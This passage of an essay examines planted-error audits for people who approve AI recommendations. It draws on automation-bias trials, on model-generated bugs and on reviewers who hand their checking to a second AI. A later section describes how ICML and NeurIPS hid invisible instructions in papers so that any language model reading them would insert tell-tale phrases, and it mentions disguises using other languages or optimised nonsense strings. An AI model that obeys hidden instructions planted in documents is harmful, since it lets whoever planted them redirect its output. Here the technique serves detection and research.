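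The airport could also base serious decisions on a separate image test that counts false alarms, as long as it doesn't test only people with low TIP scores, since that would miss screeners who inflate their scores by pressing the button more often. If it also chose a quarter of its screeners at random every six months, a screener who inflated her score this way would have a 68% chance of being tested within two years.

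## Reviewers who approve AI recommendations

Approving AI-drafted supply plans differs from screening airport bags in three ways. A bag either contains a bomb or it doesn't, but two competent officers may disagree about whether a plan leaves enough fuel in reserve. An officer may review 40 plans a month, while a screener judges thousands of bags and spends seconds on each. The officer also may never find out whether a plan she signed was sound, whereas the screener learns at once whether a bag held a planted threat.

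Much of the airport evidence still applies to her. Whatever she is reviewing, she can lower her criterion, learn to recognize planted errors by their signature, or notice that she is being tested, and a penalty will tempt her in the same ways. The size of each effect is much less certain. In the laboratory experiments on prevalence, people saw several images a minute, and the effect of a burst of targets sometimes faded within a few dozen trials. If one plan in 20 contained a planted error, the officer would see one about every ten working days, which may be too seldom to change what she expects.

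Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has suggested something close to a planted-error audit for people who check AI decisions. Its guidance, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider for ensuring that their input is meaningful, but doesn't explain how to run such an exercise. No published field study appears to have examined reviewers who approve AI recommendations and know that their employer plants errors among them.

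The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in AI output, mostly to see how often people accept them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several that paired wrong output with a disclaimer, highlighted passages or a description of the AI's typical failures. People warned this way know that the AI may be wrong, but not that someone is testing them.

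### Deliberately wrong advice for doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

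Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on them. Scores fell even though using the AI was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians consulted it.

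This is usually called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Experience only partly protects against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

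These results show room for improvement, but not that an audit would bring it about, because the researchers were studying trust in AI, not the effect of an announced test. We also can't tell from the trial's average score whether physicians who noticed an error became suspicious of the three sound recommendations.

Researchers studying AI advice have to count overreliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, separately from underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one. In signal detection terms, the overreliance rate is the miss rate and the underreliance rate is the false alarm rate.

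*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports how often people accepted wrong AI-written drafts and how often they rejected sound ones. Some reviewers were given a cognitive forcing function, a prompt that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. People prompted about the plan's assumptions accepted wrong drafts least often, and people given a "what if" prompt accepted them most often. The assumptions group also rejected sound drafts least often, while people without a prompt rejected them most often. Fewer mistakes of both kinds would suggest better judgement and not just more suspicion. But the assumptions group's rate of accepting wrong drafts did not differ significantly from that of people without a prompt, so the evidence for better judgement is tentative.

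### Students repairing planted bugs

The largest of these studies took place in a programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students asked an AI model for short C programs. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. This is close to announcing that errors have been planted, although the warning was about a fallible model, not about someone adding errors on purpose.

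The software first ran the model's code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with a "natural bug". If it passed, the software prompted the same model to write five versions with a realistic bug, and gave the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. If none did, the student received the correct code. The screen never indicated whether a bug was natural or injected.

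When the bug was injected, students more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. After a natural bug, they more often rewrote their request to the model, for instance by adding a constraint they had forgotten. Many wrote afterwards that the exercise had made them more careful about checking code.

The experiment can't show whether the students became better at noticing errors, because the platform ran the tests and showed them a case that failed. They knew there was a bug and only had to find it. They also had little opportunity to reject correct code, since it passed the tests. The officer has no such tests, which is largely why the army needs her signature.

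The difference between injected and natural bugs matters more for an audit. An injected bug was a small slip in a program that otherwise did the right thing, while a natural bug often came from a request that the student had worded badly. A reviewer who practises on planted slips may get better at finding slips but remain just as likely to approve an answer that correctly solves the wrong problem. In the officer's work, an example would be a supply plan that has the right quantities but sends them to a location the unit left last week.

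### Hearing about failures and living through them

Psychologists studied a similar question before language models existed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated technical system with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants saw it miss faults. The experimenters told the others only that it might fail.

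Participants who had seen the alarm function miss faults checked it more carefully, and they less often overlooked a fault because no alarm had sounded. But they trusted the diagnoses as much as the other group did and followed wrong ones just as often.

This suggests that an announcement will affect the officer's reviewing less than planted errors followed by feedback. Wolfe similarly found that frequent targets changed people's criterion only when they received feedback. It also suggests that a planted error will teach her to distrust only one function of the AI. If her staff delete the AI's warnings about damaged bridges, she may start checking the bridges but still accept its fuel figures. The experiment had only 24 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on how people treated the diagnoses.

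*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. A programme that only reduces overreliance would still be worthwhile, but a commander shouldn't expect one briefing to be enough.

### A plan can be wrong in more ways than staff can plant

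Airports can list most of the things they don't want on an aircraft, but the possible errors in a supply plan are harder to list. A plan can contain a wrong figure, rely on an old map, or omit medical supplies, in which case there is no wrong line to find. Any set of planted errors will cover a small part of this range, and the officer may narrow her search to that part, as she did when her staff planted only wrong quantities.

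Reusing the AI system's own mistakes makes planted errors realistic, but the staff can collect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If every reviewer overlooks missing medical supplies, that mistake will never enter the collection, and the audit will never show that reviewers overlook it. The collection will also become outdated. A new version of the AI system may stop confusing litres with gallons and start misreading dates, while the staff keep planting the old unit errors.

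The staff also need to agree on what counts as an error. They could show each altered plan to three experienced officers and use it only if all three call it wrong. That would prevent arguments like the ones the Italian guards had about nail files and Swiss cards. But it would also remove the doubtful cases, where judgement matters most, and inflate the officer's score by leaving the obvious ones.

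Counting a hit only when the reviewer gives the right reason is also harder with plans. If she rejects a plan because the road is too exposed, but the error the staff planted was a changed water ration, the record should show that she missed the planted error. Her decision to reject the plan should not be called a mistake.

### Errors written by a model

Having a language model write the planted errors saves a lot of work. Pădurean and colleagues generated theirs while students waited. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes another automatic system, used in a course where students built their own chatbots. A separate model graded each student's settings for clarity, coherence and how specific the constraints were. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it materially wrong while keeping it fluent and in the same style.

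Both systems address the most obvious signs of a planted error, such as a change in tone or formatting. The choice of mistake is harder to disguise. A model that repeatedly gets the same instruction to add a realistic error may produce mostly a few kinds, such as a loop that starts one step too early or a total that is off by a factor of ten. A reviewer who sees enough of them could learn to recognise these kinds, even when nothing about the wording seems odd.

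The rule for selecting planted errors can also leave a pattern. Pădurean and colleagues' software kept only bugs that made a hidden test fail, so students never practised on an injected bug that the tests couldn't detect. The chatbot course produced wrong answers only for students with poor settings. That made sense in a lesson about writing good instructions, but in an audit, reviewers would learn where to look. If planted errors appeared only in plans based on vague requests, the officer could read those plans closely and skim the rest.

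Her staff can test for such patterns before the audit starts. They could show a colleague 60 pairs of faulty plans, one with a planted error and one with a genuine error, and ask which error was planted. Someone guessing would get about 30 right, and would get 40 or more less than 1% of the time. A colleague who gets 40 right has probably found a pattern, and the officer, who receives feedback on the job, may find it too. The staff can also give the test to a language model, which may recognise patterns that a person would need months to learn.

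### Reviewers who hand the checking to another AI

The officer can also paste each draft into a second AI system and ask what is wrong with it, an option for which screeners have no equivalent. Whether doing so is a problem depends on what the commander wants to know and how good the second system is.

Help from other models can improve a reviewer's work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two aids together,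 so how much the traffic light contributed is unknown.

A planted-error score could exaggerate this benefit. A second model may easily detect an error inserted into a sound recommendation, because the rest of the text still fits the right answer. It may be much worse at detecting the first model's own mistakes if both models learned the same wrong fact from similar material. Suppose the second model finds 95% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, while the officer finds 70% of both by reading. If she stops reading and relies on the model, her score rises by 25 points, but her detection of real errors falls by 30 points.

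If the army allows the second system, it should audit the officer and the system as a pair, and include errors that the drafting AI actually made. If it forbids the system because it wants an independent human judgement, it has to find out whether the officer is using it anyway. The organisers of two scientific conferences recently tried to find this out about their own reviewers.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

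Some researchers who review conference papers now let a language model write the review. The machine-learning conference ICML offered its 2026 reviewers a choice between a policy that banned language models and one that permitted limited help. It assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked for violations.

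The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the paper's file, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases almost certainly came from a model. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

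The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews broke this agreement.

A hidden instruction reveals whether someone gave the paper to a model but, unlike a planted error, not whether a reviewer who read it personally would notice a mistake. It was still a concealed test that reviewers could know about. ICML's organisers had called such prompts acceptable in a 2025 statement (quoted in Willison, 2025), and Agarwal and colleagues say the method was public for almost the entire review period and easy to circumvent. Hundreds of reviewers were still careless enough to paste in the model's text.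 Nobody knows how many others removed the instruction or rewrote the review, so 1% is a minimum.

Reviewers for another large AI conference, NeurIPS 2026, responded more visibly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sara Atito, of the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. Others discussed the prompts on Reddit. Using the same prompt in several papers makes it easy to recognize.

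Sören Auer, of Leibniz University Hannover, noticed a prompt in a paper because he had converted the file to Microsoft Word. He assumed that the authors had put it there to manipulate AI reviewers, as some authors have done, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after he found a prompt in a second paper and saw the discussion online. The organisers had planted the prompts as a test, and his mistake nearly harmed authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers have since been telling reviewers who report a prompt not to penalise the paper.

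Auer also objected on principle, arguing that a trap presuming bad faith corrodes the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews nobody had put any work into. Shah isn't neutral, since he led the effort, and people who complain on social media aren't a representative sample.

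*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the research behind ICML's method, considers more elaborate disguises, such as instructions in another language and strings of apparent nonsense that an algorithm has tuned to make a model start its review with an invented citation. The officer's staff could hide something similar in a draft plan. But other software might process the plan later, and an army has good reasons to keep hidden instructions out of its orders.

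### Trust in sound advice

The officer who finds a wrong water ration may well think less of the AI system that seems to have written it, whereas a screener who finds a fake bomb projected into an X-ray image has no reason to think less of the machine. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how errors affect reliance among 577 people who could use an AI system to produce diagrams. The researchers made the system fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

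Using a bad system less is sensible, but planted errors make a system look worse than it is. If the officer's AI makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 100 and her staff plant errors in another five, the AI will appear to fail six times as often as it does. She may then ignore its advice on a night when she has no time to check it and has nothing better to go on.

Rejecting a correct recommendation can also do more damage here than at an airport, where staff search a harmless bag and return it. If the officer doubts a correct fuel figure, she may replace it with a wrong one. An audit should therefore examine the recommendations she changes as well as those she sends back.

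Feedback could limit the loss of trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which telling people about a system's limits and typical errors helped them avoid trusting it too much or too little. After each planted error, the staff could tell the officer that they wrote it and remind her how often the AI itself goes wrong. This would be honest, but it may weaken the programme, because an officer who fully believes that the AI fails once in 100 plans and that the other errors are tests has less reason to worry about the plan in front of her. The commander would have to find out by experiment how much reassurance the officer can hear before she goes back to skimming.

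### Twenty-four planted errors a year

The officer reviews 40 plans a month, or 480 a year. If her staff plant errors in 5% of them, she sees 24 planted errors a year. The airport's screeners needed 93 to 189 planted items for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, and she would take four to eight years to see that many. Reaching 0.9, the level for decisions with serious consequences, would take 15 to 30 years. The Spearman–Brown formula gives her score for a single year a reliability of only 0.2 to 0.4.

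Planting more errors doesn't solve the problem, because the staff would have to plant errors in a third of all her plans to reach even 159 a year, the airport's lowest figure for a reliability of 0.8.

The airport's figures may not fit her colleagues. The screeners had passed the same tests and differed little, while officers who approve AI plans might range from careful readers to people who sign everything. If the officers' true hit rates averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 24 planted errors would give a reliability of about 0.8. Her commander can't assume these values, but he could estimate them by pooling all the officers' results from the first year.

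For one person, the uncertainty remains large. An officer who catches 19 of 24 planted errors in a year has a hit rate of 79%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 91%. If the 24 are split evenly among six kinds of error, there are four of each, and someone who tends to find only half the wrong dates would still catch all four in about one year out of 16.

Twenty-four planted errors are enough to identify an officer who hardly reads the plans. An officer who catches 80% of errors on average would catch 12 or fewer about once in a thousand years of testing, while one who catches 30% would do so in 99% of years. A result that low justifies a conversation with the officer and a closer look at her work, but the difference between 17 and 21 is too small to justify either.

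Her false alarm rate is easier to measure because the other 456 plans all count towards it. If she sends back 10% of them, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Someone has to read those plans, about 46 a year, to check whether they were sound, but any real errors among them are worth knowing about anyway.

The commander can learn most by pooling the officers' results. Twenty officers would see 480 planted errors a year, enough to measure their combined hit rate to within about four percentage points, as long as the errors are all different. With 80 errors of each of six kinds, he could discover that the whole group overlooks missing medical supplies. He could then add a line to the checklist, or have the AI system list what it left out, without deciding which officer is to blame.
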